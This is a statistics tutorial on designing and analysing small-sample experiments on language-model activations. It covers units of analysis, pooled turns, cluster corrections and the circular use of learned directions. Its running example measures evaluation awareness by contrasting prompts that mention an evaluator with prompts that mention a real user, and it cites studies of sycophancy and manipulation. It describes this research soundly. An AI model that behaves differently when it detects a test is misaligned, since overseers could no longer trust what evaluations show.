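# Planning and analysing small-sample experiments on language-model activations

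## What is measured, and why few samples and many dimensions cause two different problems

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Between input and output, it produces large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers record activations to learn what information a model carries about its input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a prompt looks like a test. Many of these studies are experiments in which a researcher runs the model under two conditions and checks whether the activations differ.

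Such an experiment may have a dozen conversations, while each recording has thousands of coordinates. Some analyses cannot give sound results with so few observations in so many dimensions, but for others the number of dimensions does not matter.

### From a conversation to one number

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. A stack of layers then transforms each list, mixing in information from other positions, so that the list for "bank" comes to depend on the sentence around it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes these steps and notes that each list typically stays the same length throughout.

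An activation vector is the list of d numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token position, where d is the hidden dimension. The hidden dimension is 2,048 for the smallest model studied in *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) and 4,096 for Llama-3-8B. With 32 layers and d = 4,096, a conversation of 2,000 tokens yields 64,000 activation vectors, or about 262 million numbers.

Researchers discard nearly all of these activations. They usually pick one layer, then either take the vector at the last token or average the vectors over a stretch of text. This leaves one vector per prompt, which they compare across conditions.

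The cleanest comparisons use prompt pairs, whose two prompts differ only in the thing under study. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 such pairs from earlier work. One prompt in each pair contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's last-token activation vector from the other's. The result is called a pair difference, and here it is a vector with d coordinates.

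Matching can go further by keeping the response itself the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model generates one response under neutral instructions, then processes it twice, after two different sets of instructions. Because the response is identical both times, the pair difference cannot reflect what it said. The difference also cannot show that the model would behave differently under the two sets of instructions.

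Averaging the pair differences gives the difference-in-means direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes the version without pairs, which averages the activations collected in each condition and subtracts one average from the other. With matched pairs, both methods give the same vector because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The name also covers some looser practices. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which averages over about 50 pairs per behaviour, points out that one well-known method uses the difference from a single pair, without averaging.

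For example, suppose d = 3 and two pairs give the differences (4, 3, 1) and (2, 5, −1). Their mean is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). We score a new activation vector, say (1, 2, 7), by multiplying it by the direction coordinate by coordinate and adding the products: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 2.2. This number is the projection of the vector on the direction. The 7 has no effect because the direction's third coordinate is 0.

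Projection can reduce a long recording to a series of numbers short enough to plot. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over the tokens of each turn and projected each average onto a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other roles. This gave one number for each turn of the conversation.

### Why there are so few conversations

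Samples are few because someone has to write the scenarios. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey an emotion without using any emotion word, and compared them with 96 neutral texts. The vignettes cover eight emotions, so only 12 can be used to study grief alone. Long conversations take more work to write and add few independent samples, because the turns within a conversation depend on each other.

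Labelling examples also takes effort. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares methods for altering a model's behaviour using 6, 12, 36 or 72 labelled examples per concept, against a full set of 144. Even the full set is far smaller than the hidden dimension of any model mentioned so far.

Some behaviours are so rare that even a large sample contains few examples. Heidari and Memarian's team had another model grade 3,000 responses from each of six models for signs that the responding model had recognised a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, and only five of Nemotron3-49B's (0.17%) scored above zero. A comparison of that model's activations with and without the behaviour would therefore have only five examples of the behaviour, however many responses scored zero. The same problem occurs in robotics, where *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*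 (2026) contrasts a robot-control model's activations in successful and failed attempts. Six of its 17 tasks had at most three successes.

Filtering shrinks the sample further. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a pair only when the model answers both prompts correctly, so several of its experiments used fewer than the planned 100 pairs.

### The statistical terms, in a study with 12 pairs

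Suppose a researcher has 12 matched pairs of conversations. The two conversations in a pair have the same task and user wording, except that one opening message mentions an evaluator and the other mentions a real user. The model has 32 layers and d = 4,096. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the same figures for the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two openly released models, and Llama-3-8B has them too. The unit of analysis (what counts as one independent observation) is the pair, so N = 12, even though there are 24 conversations.

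Suppose an earlier project supplied a direction and a layer. The researcher averages each conversation's activations at that layer, projects the average onto the direction, and subtracts within pairs, which gives one number per pair. Say the 12 numbers have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no effect, and here that the pair differences centre on zero. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that these other assumptions include that nobody used interim results to decide which analysis to present. In the example, the t-statistic, which is the mean divided by its standard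 error, is 0.6 / (1.0/√12) = 2.08. If the pair differences follow a normal distribution, the two-sided p-value is about 0.06.

The significance level is the p-value below which the researcher rejects the null hypothesis, conventionally 0.05. The researcher has to set it before collecting the data, and it limits how often the procedure would reject a true null hypothesis over many repetitions. A p-value of 0.06 narrowly misses the conventional cut-off, but it does not mean that there is a 6% chance of no effect. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that this misreading is very common, even among people with statistical training.

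A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test on the same data would not reject at the 0.05 level. If the assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals contain the true value over many repetitions. Here the interval runs from −0.04 to 1.24. Reporting it is much more informative than reporting only "not significant", because it shows that the data are compatible with no effect and also with an effect twice as large as the observed mean.

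The standardised effect, δ, is the mean pair difference divided by the standard deviation of the pair differences, which is 0.6 here. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls this quantity Cohen's d_z. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, which is useful because the raw scale of a projection varies across layers and models. The t-statistic is δ√N, so with 48 pairs and the same δ, t would be 4.16. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* uses this relation to separate the size of an effect from the precision of its estimate.

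Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size is real. If the true δ is 0.6 and the differences are normal, a t-test on 12 pairs has a power of roughly 47%, so it would miss the effect slightly more than half the time. *Not All Skills Help* (2026), which studies whether individual stored skills help an AI agent, reports a similar result from a simulation. Its test detected an effect of fixed size 38.5% of the time with 12 observations, 80% with 30 and 98% with 50.

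### Testing a fixed score and estimating a vector

Those calculations did not use the hidden dimension, 4,096. The researcher had a direction before the study began, so each pair contributed one number and the test used 12 numbers. If σ is the standard deviation of the pair differences along that direction, the standard error of their mean is σ/√N, whatever the hidden dimension. The chance of detecting an effect depends on N and δ. The direction may be a poor one, in which case δ will be small and the test will probably find nothing, but the model's many coordinates do not raise the false-alarm rate.

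Now suppose that there is no earlier project and the researcher wants to learn the direction itself from the 12 pairs. The target is a vector with 4,096 unknown coordinates, and each coordinate of the estimated mean has its own error. The errors add up:

expected squared error = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²) / N

where σ₁² is the variance of the pair differences in coordinate 1, and so on.

Suppose each of the 4,096 coordinates varies independently with variance 1, and the true mean difference is a vector of length 2. Along the true direction, δ is 2, which is very large. A researcher who knew that direction in advance could expect a t-statistic of around 7 from 12 pairs. But the estimated mean has an expected squared error of 4,096/12 = 341, so the error vector is about 18.5 long, while the true difference is only 2 long. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 2/√(4 + 341)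 = 0.11, which makes them almost perpendicular, at about 84 degrees. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take roughly 4,400 pairs.

So the same 12 pairs can be ample for a test and hopeless for an estimate.

The error depends on how the variance is spread across coordinates, as well as on the ratio of N to d. If d is still 4,096 but the pair differences vary in only ten coordinates, each with variance 1, and the true difference lies along one of those ten, the squared error drops to 10/12 = 0.83 and the cosine rises to about 0.91.

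Where real activations fall between these extremes has to be measured. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over many responses for each of several hundred roles, and found that 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between the averages. This suggests that the variance is concentrated in a few directions. But averages over many responses are much less noisy than single conversations, and the directions of this role space explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat responses. The result Heidari and colleagues got from 16 pairs is also somewhat encouraging. In all six models, the direction computed from those pairs separated evaluation prompts from ordinary user prompts better than chance at the best layer. However, the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so they also differed in other ways.

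Other vector-valued estimates are harder. A linear classifier, which predicts the condition from a weighted sum of coordinates, needs 4,096 weights, but 24 conversations supply only 24 labels. Unless the activation vectors are linearly dependent, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all 24 labels. A linear map from one layer's activations to another's has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, coefficients. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, where the answer changes from sample to sample, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible answers fit equally well. A classifier trained on 24 conversations has both problems. Braun notes that a more flexible method can represent more complicated relationships but is also more likely to fit chance patterns in a small training set.

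The favourable case holds only if the direction was fixed before the study began. If the 12 test pairs are also used to estimate the direction, their noise affects both the direction and the score, and the 4,096 dimensions become a problem again. One solution is to estimate the direction from a larger, separate dataset. *Representation Without Control* (2026) computes a direction from 756 matched pairs and freezes it before scoring held-out material, which includes a fresh set of 40 pairs. Similarly, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, the layer and the token position before any test evaluation.

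### The order of the decisions

The researcher first chooses the unit of analysis, because N is the number of units and every later calculation uses N. The next choice is the outcome, which means the layer, the token positions, and the direction or other rule that turns a conversation into a number. If no such rule exists yet, the researcher has to find one on separate data or choose a method that accounts for the search. The unit and the outcome narrow the choice of test. The researcher then calculates the sample size from the test, the significance level, the desired power and the smallest δ worth detecting. This calculation has to come after the choice of test because different tests need different numbers of pairs to detect the same effect.

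After collecting the data, the researcher estimates the effect size and its confidence interval. If the question requires it, the researcher also estimates a direction, a classifier or a linear map, and checks it on unseen conversations. The researcher reports all these choices and marks those made after looking at the data.

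## Deciding what counts as one observation, and what goes wrong when data are pooled

The researcher with 12 matched pairs of conversations has a sample of 12, because anything peculiar to a pair, such as an unusual task or a stiffly worded opening, affects all its turns and tokens together. If every conversation has 10 turns of 200 tokens, the pairs also yield 120 turn-level differences and 24,000 token-level ones. Statistical software will accept any of these numbers as N, and the larger ones tend to produce smaller p-values even though the researcher has written no more pairs.

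The ecologist Hurlbert called this mistake pseudoreplication. In language-model evaluation, the advice to avoid it goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population. If a model answers each question several times, Miller advises averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error across those averages. Anthropic, where Miller worked, reported that standard errors that account for groups of related questions can be over three times as large as naive ones. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses* examines a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that prompted a model repeatedly. It shows that ignoring the correlation between responses leads to misleading claims of significance.

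### Which measurements are new observations

Turns within a conversation depend on one another because the model bases each response on everything before it, and the user then replies to that response. Tokens depend on one another even more closely, because the activations at one position are computed partly from those at earlier positions. Items within a single reply are also dependent. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five probability estimates in one reply and did not count them as independent samples, because the model generates all five in one pass, each following on from the last.

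Paraphrases of a question share its topic and difficulty. Repeated generations from one prompt show how much the model's response to that prompt varies, but not how it would respond to other prompts.

Running the same text through the model again adds no information, because processing a fixed text involves no sampling and the activation vectors come out the same, apart from rounding. Repeated generations from the same prompt are also nearly identical at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)* (2025) used this setting to present 30 user interactions to four models under four conditions. This gave 480 trials, which the analysis groups by interaction into 30 clusters.

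Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, describes a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. The completions differed because of how the server batched requests, and the variation disappeared when the testers used software whose output does not depend on batching. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists this kind of hardware variation alongside sampling as a source of unstable results. Such variation is worth recording, but it does not replace new prompts.

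Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get more precise results, because it can make them less precise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With many sampled answers per question, the variance of the question averages is 1/12. At temperature 0, each question scores either 0 or 1 every time, so the variance is 1/4, and repeating the questions does not reduce it.

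What counts as one observation depends on the claim. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked five models to list as many animals as they could, using one prompt and 100 random seeds for each combination of model and layer. The 100 seeds are independent observations for a claim about how one of these models lists animals when given this prompt, but the study has only one prompt to support a claim about listing in general. One way to check the choice of unit is to ask what someone repeating the study would have to sample anew to test the claim.

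What counts as one observation also depends on how the researcher assigned the conditions. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) put four AI agents through ten-round debates under five conditions and collected 4,000 messages. Because each debate took place under a single condition, the analysis uses one value per debate, or 100 values. The unit can also be larger than a conversation. If the researcher in our example had made the 12 pairs by rewording each of four scenarios three times, N would be closer to 4 than to 12.

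For a claim about language models in general, one model is one observation, however many prompts are used. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has thousands of generations but only one base model. Leckie's team repeated their experiments in five models. If positive and negative results were equally likely in each model, five independent models would all agree in sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. But models are rarely independent, because developers reuse training data and methods. Researchers also don't pick models at random from a defined population. Reporting each model's result separately is therefore usually more informative than calculating a p-value across models.

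### How much a repeated measurement is worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between units rather than within them. It is 0 when turns from the same conversation are no more alike than turns from different ones, and 1 when all turns in a conversation have the same value.

Suppose N conversations have m turns each, and the turn scores have total variance σ². The variance of the overall mean is

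(σ²/N)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The first term in the brackets comes from differences between conversations, and adding turns does not change it. The second comes from variation within conversations and shrinks as m grows. With independent turns the variance would be σ²/(Nm). Dividing the true variance by this gives the design effect, a quantity that Kish introduced for surveys:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

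The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, and it equals Nm divided by the design effect.

Suppose an experiment has 12 conversations of 10 turns each, and the correlation between turns in the same conversation is ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 120 turns provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. The true standard error is √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times the one calculated by treating the turns as independent. A researcher who runs an ordinary t-test on the 120 turns at the 0.05 level would reject a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time.

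Longer conversations would reduce the variance by at most 9%, because the term in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 with 10 turns and 0.5 with infinitely many. The researcher could get the same reduction by going from 12 conversations to a little over 13. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result for repeated sampling. In an analysis by Žatuchin, increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient (on a scale from 0 to 1) only from 0.347 to 0.365.

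The benefit of extra turns per conversation depends on ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. With ρ = 0.1, going from 10 turns to infinitely many would cut the variance by 47%, so extra turns may be worth having if they are easy to collect. Researchers can estimate ρ from pilot data. Suppose each conversation has 10 turns, the conversation means have a variance of 0.55, and the turns within a conversation have a variance of 0.5. Within-conversation noise contributes 0.5/10 = 0.05 to the variance of the means, which leaves 0.5 between conversations. Then ρ = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. In a paired study, the calculation should use the turn-level pair differences rather than the raw scores, because subtraction removes some of what the turns have in common.

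The design effect assumes that any two turns in a conversation are equally correlated. Often, neighbouring turns are more alike than distant ones. If each turn has a correlation of r with the turn before, r² with the turn before that, and so on, then a long series of n turns is worth about

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent turns for estimating its mean. With r = 0.8, 200 turns are worth about 22 and 30 turns are worth about 3. Under this pattern, longer conversations do keep adding information, since distant turns are nearly independent. But it is information about the level this one conversation would settle at if it continued. How much that level varies between conversations is a separate matter, and the formula does not take it into account.

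### Two studies that counted their units

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured ρ in an audit of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. The audit gave 350 prompts to eight variants of Google's Gemini under three sets of instructions, which produced 8,830 scored responses, or about 25 per prompt. The intraclass correlation by prompt was 0.171. With 25 responses per prompt, even this fairly low correlation gives a design effect of 5.15, so the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Keough originally analysed the responses as if they were independent and reports that the confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times wider.

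The effective sample size of 1,716 is right for an overall average, such as the mean sycophancy score, but I would not use it to compare Gemini generations.

Every generation answered the same prompts, so a prompt that invites flattery raises the scores of both generations being compared, and its effect largely cancels out. Keough's re-test supports this. A paired test across the 350 prompts gave a statistic of 243, against 294 for the test that treated all responses as independent. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the 17% drop is far smaller than a factor of five. The difference between generations is beyond doubt under either test.

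*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* fixes its unit of analysis in advance. Each cluster consists of one evaluation prompt, its paraphrases and every generation from them, and the analysis computes each statistic within clusters before comparing across them. This makes the sample much smaller. In one experiment, 195 prompt identifiers form 75 clusters. In two others, 670 generations form 52 clusters and 5,200 generations form 8.

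The paper also lists its own exceptions, one of which affects a conclusion. One experiment was meant to show that an effect was negligible, which the paper had defined as smaller than 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The 95% interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, inside those limits, but the calculation used all 195 rows rather than the 75 clusters. If the paraphrases in a cluster carried no separate information, the interval would be √(195/75) ≈ 1.6 times as wide, running from about −0.48 to 0.28 and crossing the lower limit. The paper therefore claims only that the test did not detect an effect.

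Changing the unit of observation can change the estimate as well as its interval. One contrast in the same paper is 2.7% larger when calculated over rows than over clusters, because prompts with more paraphrases get more weight in the row-level average.

Fine-tuned models add another level of variation, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. Resampling prompts can't measure that difference. When the paper compares separately trained models, it estimates the variation between seeds and adds it to the interval.

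### Schessl's re-analysis of 202 conversations

The largest direct study of pooled turns is *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026). It uses 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 turn pairs (a user message and the response to it). A language model labelled every turn pair for three traits, including whether the response was manipulative. Schessl calculated 66 metrics for each turn, such as how far its meaning moved from the previous turn's, and correlated them with the labels.

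Pooling all the turns gave 81 significant associations after a correction for the number of tests. Schessl re-tested each one in two ways, by replacing the number of turns, n, with the effective number, n(1 − r)/(1 + r), and by resampling whole conversations. An association survived only if both p-values were below 0.05. Forty-seven survived and 34 (42%) did not.

If a metric has a correlation of 0.15 with a label over 200 turns, treating the turns as independent gives t = 2.14 and p = 0.034. If the metric's correlation from one turn to the next is 0.8, the first method gives an effective sample size of 22, so t falls to 0.68 and p rises to about 0.5. The estimated correlation is still 0.15, but there is now almost no evidence for it.

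This correction is too severe for most correlations because the formula n(1 − r)/(1 + r) applies to the mean of one series. For a correlation between two series, the standard approximation replaces r with the product of their turn-to-turn correlations, r₁r₂. If the label in the worked case also had a turn-to-turn correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size would be 200 × (1 − 0.64)/(1 + 0.64) = 44, and p would be about 0.33. If the label were uncorrelated from turn to turn, the original p-value of 0.034 would stand.

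Schessl disagrees on this last point, mistakenly claiming that the pooled test would give about 70% false positives for a strongly persistent metric even with randomly assigned labels. If a coin flip decides each label, every arrangement of labels across the turns is equally likely, however persistent the metric is, so the pooled test keeps its false positive rate of about 5%. Real labels do persist, because a manipulative stretch of conversation lasts several turns, so some correction is necessary. But the share of findings that fail because of dependence alone is probably below 42%.

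A finding that fails a stricter test may still be true. Schessl set aside 50 of the conversations and used them to check the findings from the other 152. Of the 44 findings that survived correction in those 152, 25 (57%) replicated, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that passed only the pooled test. Surviving correction is therefore a good sign, but 30% is still far more than chance would produce, which suggests that a fair number of the "spurious" associations were real but weak.

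The gap between 57% and 30% is also weaker support for the correction than it looks. Any stricter threshold selects stronger associations, which replicate more often, whether or not the threshold accounts for dependence. And the 74 findings are not independent, because some metrics are smoothed or otherwise modified versions of others.

The results for the manipulation label do not really support Schessl's argument that a metric's turn-to-turn correlation determines whether a finding is robust. All three findings from rolling averages survived despite a correlation of 0.91, while both findings from compression-based metrics failed at 0.11. In a group of "derived features", 6 of the 11 findings failed at 0.20. One likely reason is that Schessl calculated the correlation within each conversation, so it does not reflect the differences between conversations that resampling whole conversations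 takes into account.

The most serious limitation is that all 202 conversations come from five people. Each person has a style and favourite topics, so the conversations are themselves clustered by person. Resampling conversations treats two conversations by the same user as independent, so even the 47 surviving associations may have p-values that are too small. The 50 held-out conversations come from the same pool of users, so they can't show whether the findings apply to anyone else. The study does show that the choice of unit can change the result for a large share of findings, and the practice it criticises seems to be common. Schessl surveyed 30 papers that report statistics on turns and found that 26 did not account for dependence between turns.

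### How pooling can create or reverse an association

Ignoring groups can also give an effect the wrong sign. Suppose a researcher uses two models to compare conversations that mention an evaluator with conversations that mention a real user, and scores each conversation by projecting its activations onto some direction. The following numbers are invented.

| | Mentions an evaluator | Mentions a real user | Difference |
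|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | mean 11 (2 conversations) | mean 10 (8 conversations) | +1 |
| Model B | mean 3 (8 conversations) | mean 2 (2 conversations) | +1 |
| Pooled | mean 4.6 (10 conversations) | mean 8.4 (10 conversations) | −3.8 |

Mentioning an evaluator raises the score by 1 in each model, but appears to lower it by 3.8 in the pooled data. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because Model A has much higher scores in general and most of its conversations mention a real user. If mentioning an evaluator had no effect in either model, so that both means were 10 in Model A and both were 2 in Model B, the pooled difference would be −4.8, and the researcher would wrongly report a large effect.

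Pooling data is especially likely to mislead in activation studies because the scale of a projection varies between models and layers. Differences in topic can cause the same problem. If most of the evaluator conversations are about programming and most of the others are about cooking, the comparison is partly between programming and cooking.

Matched pairs prevent the reversal because both conversations in a pair have the same model and topic. More generally, the reversal cannot occur if every group has the same proportion of each condition. But neither precaution prevents a misleading correlation between two measured quantities. If Model A has both higher projections and more sycophantic responses than Model B, pooling can produce a positive correlation between projection and sycophancy even if there is none within either model. Calculating the correlation separately for each model avoids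 this, as does first subtracting each model's mean from both quantities. Schessl's pooled correlations could have the same problem because they mix five users and four chatbots.

### Four ways to analyse grouped data

The simplest remedy is to reduce each unit to one number, usually its mean, and analyse the N numbers. This requires no assumption about how turns depend on one another. It also suits small samples, because it allows an exact test on the unit means.

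Taking one mean from each conversation gives them all the same weight, which is nearly right if ρ = 0.5, even when their lengths differ greatly. Schessl's conversations range from 11 to 507 turn pairs. With ρ = 0.5, the variance of a conversation's mean is 0.545σ² for 11 turn pairs and 0.501σ² for 507, so the longest conversation should get only slightly more weight than the shortest, whereas a pooled analysis would give it 46 times as much.

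Averaging discards changes within a conversation, but a different single-number summary can capture them. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a projection rises during a conversation can fit a slope to each conversation and test whether the N slopes centre on zero.

The second remedy is the cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws N conversations at random with replacement, keeps all the turns from each, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The method works for almost any statistic and for conversations of unequal length. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that applies it to repeated answers or related questions.

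The third remedy, cluster-robust standard errors, keeps the ordinary estimate from the pooled data but calculates its standard error from the total error in each conversation rather than from individual turns. The fourth, a mixed model, treats each conversation's level as a draw from a normal distribution and estimates the variance between and within conversations. Mixed models are the most flexible of the four because they can handle designs that run every prompt on every model, and predictors that change from turn to turn.

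These last three methods all use only N conversations to estimate how much conversations vary. With N = 12 and normal data, the 95% confidence interval for that variance runs from half to almost three times the estimate. A t-test on unit means is subject to the same uncertainty but allows for it by using the t distribution, which is wider than the normal. The other three methods, in their basic forms, do not fully allow for it.

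With few units, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval that is too narrow. For normal data from 12 units, a 95% bootstrap interval for a mean is about 15% narrower than the correct one and misses the true value about 9% of the time instead of 5%. With five units, it misses about 15% of the time. If all five unit means are positive, the mean of every resample is also positive, so the bootstrap p-value is zero. Yet when there is no real effect, all five means will still have the same sign one time in 16.

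Cluster-robust standard errors are too small on average when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and false-positive rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Corrections exist, but for a simple mean with conversations of equal length, the usual one gives exactly the same result as a t-test on the conversation means, so the more complicated method has no advantage.

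Mixed models can fail in a less obvious way when ρ is small and there are few conversations. The estimated variance between conversations may come out as exactly zero, and the model then treats all turns as independent. This can be a serious error even when ρ is small, because with ρ = 0.05 and 100 turns per conversation the design effect is still nearly 6. The model also needs a separate term if the effect of the condition varies between conversations, and a dozen conversations give a poor estimate of that variation.

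Averaging by unit does not solve every small-sample problem either. Error bars of the kind Miller recommends rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the mean of many independent observations is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars are reliable with thousands of questions but not with fewer than a few hundred. With a dozen conversations, the safest choice is one number per conversation and an exact test. The other three methods become useful with about 50 or more units, or when the question cannot be reduced to one number per unit.

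The choice of unit also matters outside significance tests. When a researcher trains a classifier on activations, all the turns of a conversation have to go together into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the classifier can score well by recognising the conversation.

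## Turning activation vectors into a test without using the data twice

If a researcher has 12 matched pairs and no direction from an earlier project, they could average the 12 pair differences, project each difference onto that average, and test whether the 12 scores are above zero. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, this test can reject the null hypothesis practically every time, even if the two conditions do not differ.

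Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for the mistake of using the same data to select something and then to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked all 134 fMRI brain-imaging studies published in five leading journals in 2008. At least 57 of them (42%) contained double dipping.

### Why a direction fits the pairs that produced it

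Let D₁, …, D₁₂ be the pair differences, D̄ their mean and |D̄| the length of that mean. The score of pair i, which is its projection on the mean direction, is

sᵢ = Dᵢ·D̄ / |D̄|

and the mean of the scores is D̄·D̄ / |D̄| = |D̄|. The mean score is simply the length of the mean vector, which is never negative.

Suppose the pair differences are pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1. D̄ then has length about √(d/N) = 18.5, as in the earlier calculation of estimation error. The scores still have a standard deviation of about 1, so their mean is about 18.5 standard deviations above zero.

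All 12 scores are positive because each pair was used to compute the direction that scores it. The score Dᵢ·D̄ is one-twelfth of the sum of two parts. The first is Dᵢ·Dᵢ, a sum of 4,096 squares that comes to about 4,096. The second is the sum of the products of Dᵢ with the other 11 pair differences, which centres on zero and has a standard deviation of only √(11 × 4,096) ≈ 212. The first part is so much larger than the second that it determines the sign of the score.

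A sign-flip test recomputes the statistic for every combination of signs on the pair differences. For these 12 scores, only two of the 4,096 combinations give a statistic as extreme as the observed one, so p = 2/4,096 ≈ 0.0005. The t-statistic is about √12 × 18.5 = 64. In general it is about √d, so collecting more pairs does not help.

Even a few dimensions inflate the false-positive rate. With 12 pairs and normal noise, a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level has the correct rate of 5% if d = 1, but the rate is 13% if the noise varies in two dimensions and 87% if it varies in ten. No fixed adjustment to the p-value can repair the test, because the size of the error depends on how many dimensions the noise occupies, which the researcher usually does not know.

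### A direction from other data

If the direction comes from other conversations, no test pair contributes to it, so the score no longer contains the product Dᵢ·Dᵢ. The scores then centre on zero under the null hypothesis, and the researcher can use any test suited to 12 ordinary numbers. The other conversations must not be rewordings of the test scenarios, and the researcher must also use them to choose the layer and token positions.

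Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, where they looked for information about upcoming story events in the activations of four models. For each model, they used 300 stories to fit classifiers, 100 to choose a layer and 100 for the final test, and they kept all the activations from a story in the same set.

Their follow-up experiment separated model selection from testing less cleanly, as they acknowledge. They added a direction to a model's activations while it wrote stories, to change how many of the events were social. They chose between two models using a pilot with 30 random seeds, then included all 30 among the 100 seeds in the main experiment. The overlap probably matters little. At the second-highest strength, the direction raised the share of social events by 12.8 percentage points in the pilot and 17.1 in the main experiment. If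 the repeated seeds produced the same stories, the average increase in the 70 new seeds was about 19 points. Under the same assumption, the increase at the highest strength was 31.1 points in the pilot and about 24 in the new seeds, which is still a large effect.

### Splitting the sample

Without other data, the researcher can estimate the direction from some of the pairs and test it on the rest. Kim and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* that a test of this kind is valid no matter how the dimension grows with the sample size. For a single mean, their statistic is essentially the t-statistic of the scores obtained by projecting one part's pairs onto the other part's mean, as written out in *Dimension-agnostic Change Point Detection* (2023). Kim and Ramdas compare it with a normal distribution, an approximation for large samples. With six test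 pairs, a sign-flip test on the scores is safer.

Kim and Ramdas report that splitting the sample reduces efficiency by a factor of √2 compared with the best tests that use the whole sample. For weak effects and large samples, a researcher would need about 1.4 times as many pairs to get the same power.

Small samples also limit how low an exact p-value can go. Four test pairs cannot give p < 0.05, so splitting eight pairs evenly leaves too few for the test. Five test pairs are just enough if the test is one-sided, which is legitimate because the first part of the sample predicts the sign of the effect as well as its direction in activation space.

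How much power remains after the split depends on how well so few pairs can estimate a direction. Suppose again that the true difference has length 2 and the noise has variance 1. If the noise affects all 4,096 coordinates, a direction estimated from six pairs has a cosine of only 0.08 with the true one, and δ on the test pairs falls from 2 to about 0.15, so the test is valid but almost useless. If the noise and the difference are limited to the same ten coordinates, the cosine is about 0.84 and δ is about 1.7, which six pairs can often detect.

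A different random split gives a different p-value, so the researcher should fix the split in advance. Trying several splits and reporting the best result also uses the data twice. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (Liu, Yu and Li, 2022) develops a test that uses many splits without this problem. The estimated direction doesn't have to be the mean difference. *Cross Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (Wang and Cui, 2025) derives several directions from the covariance matrix of one random half of the data, then runs the test on the other half.

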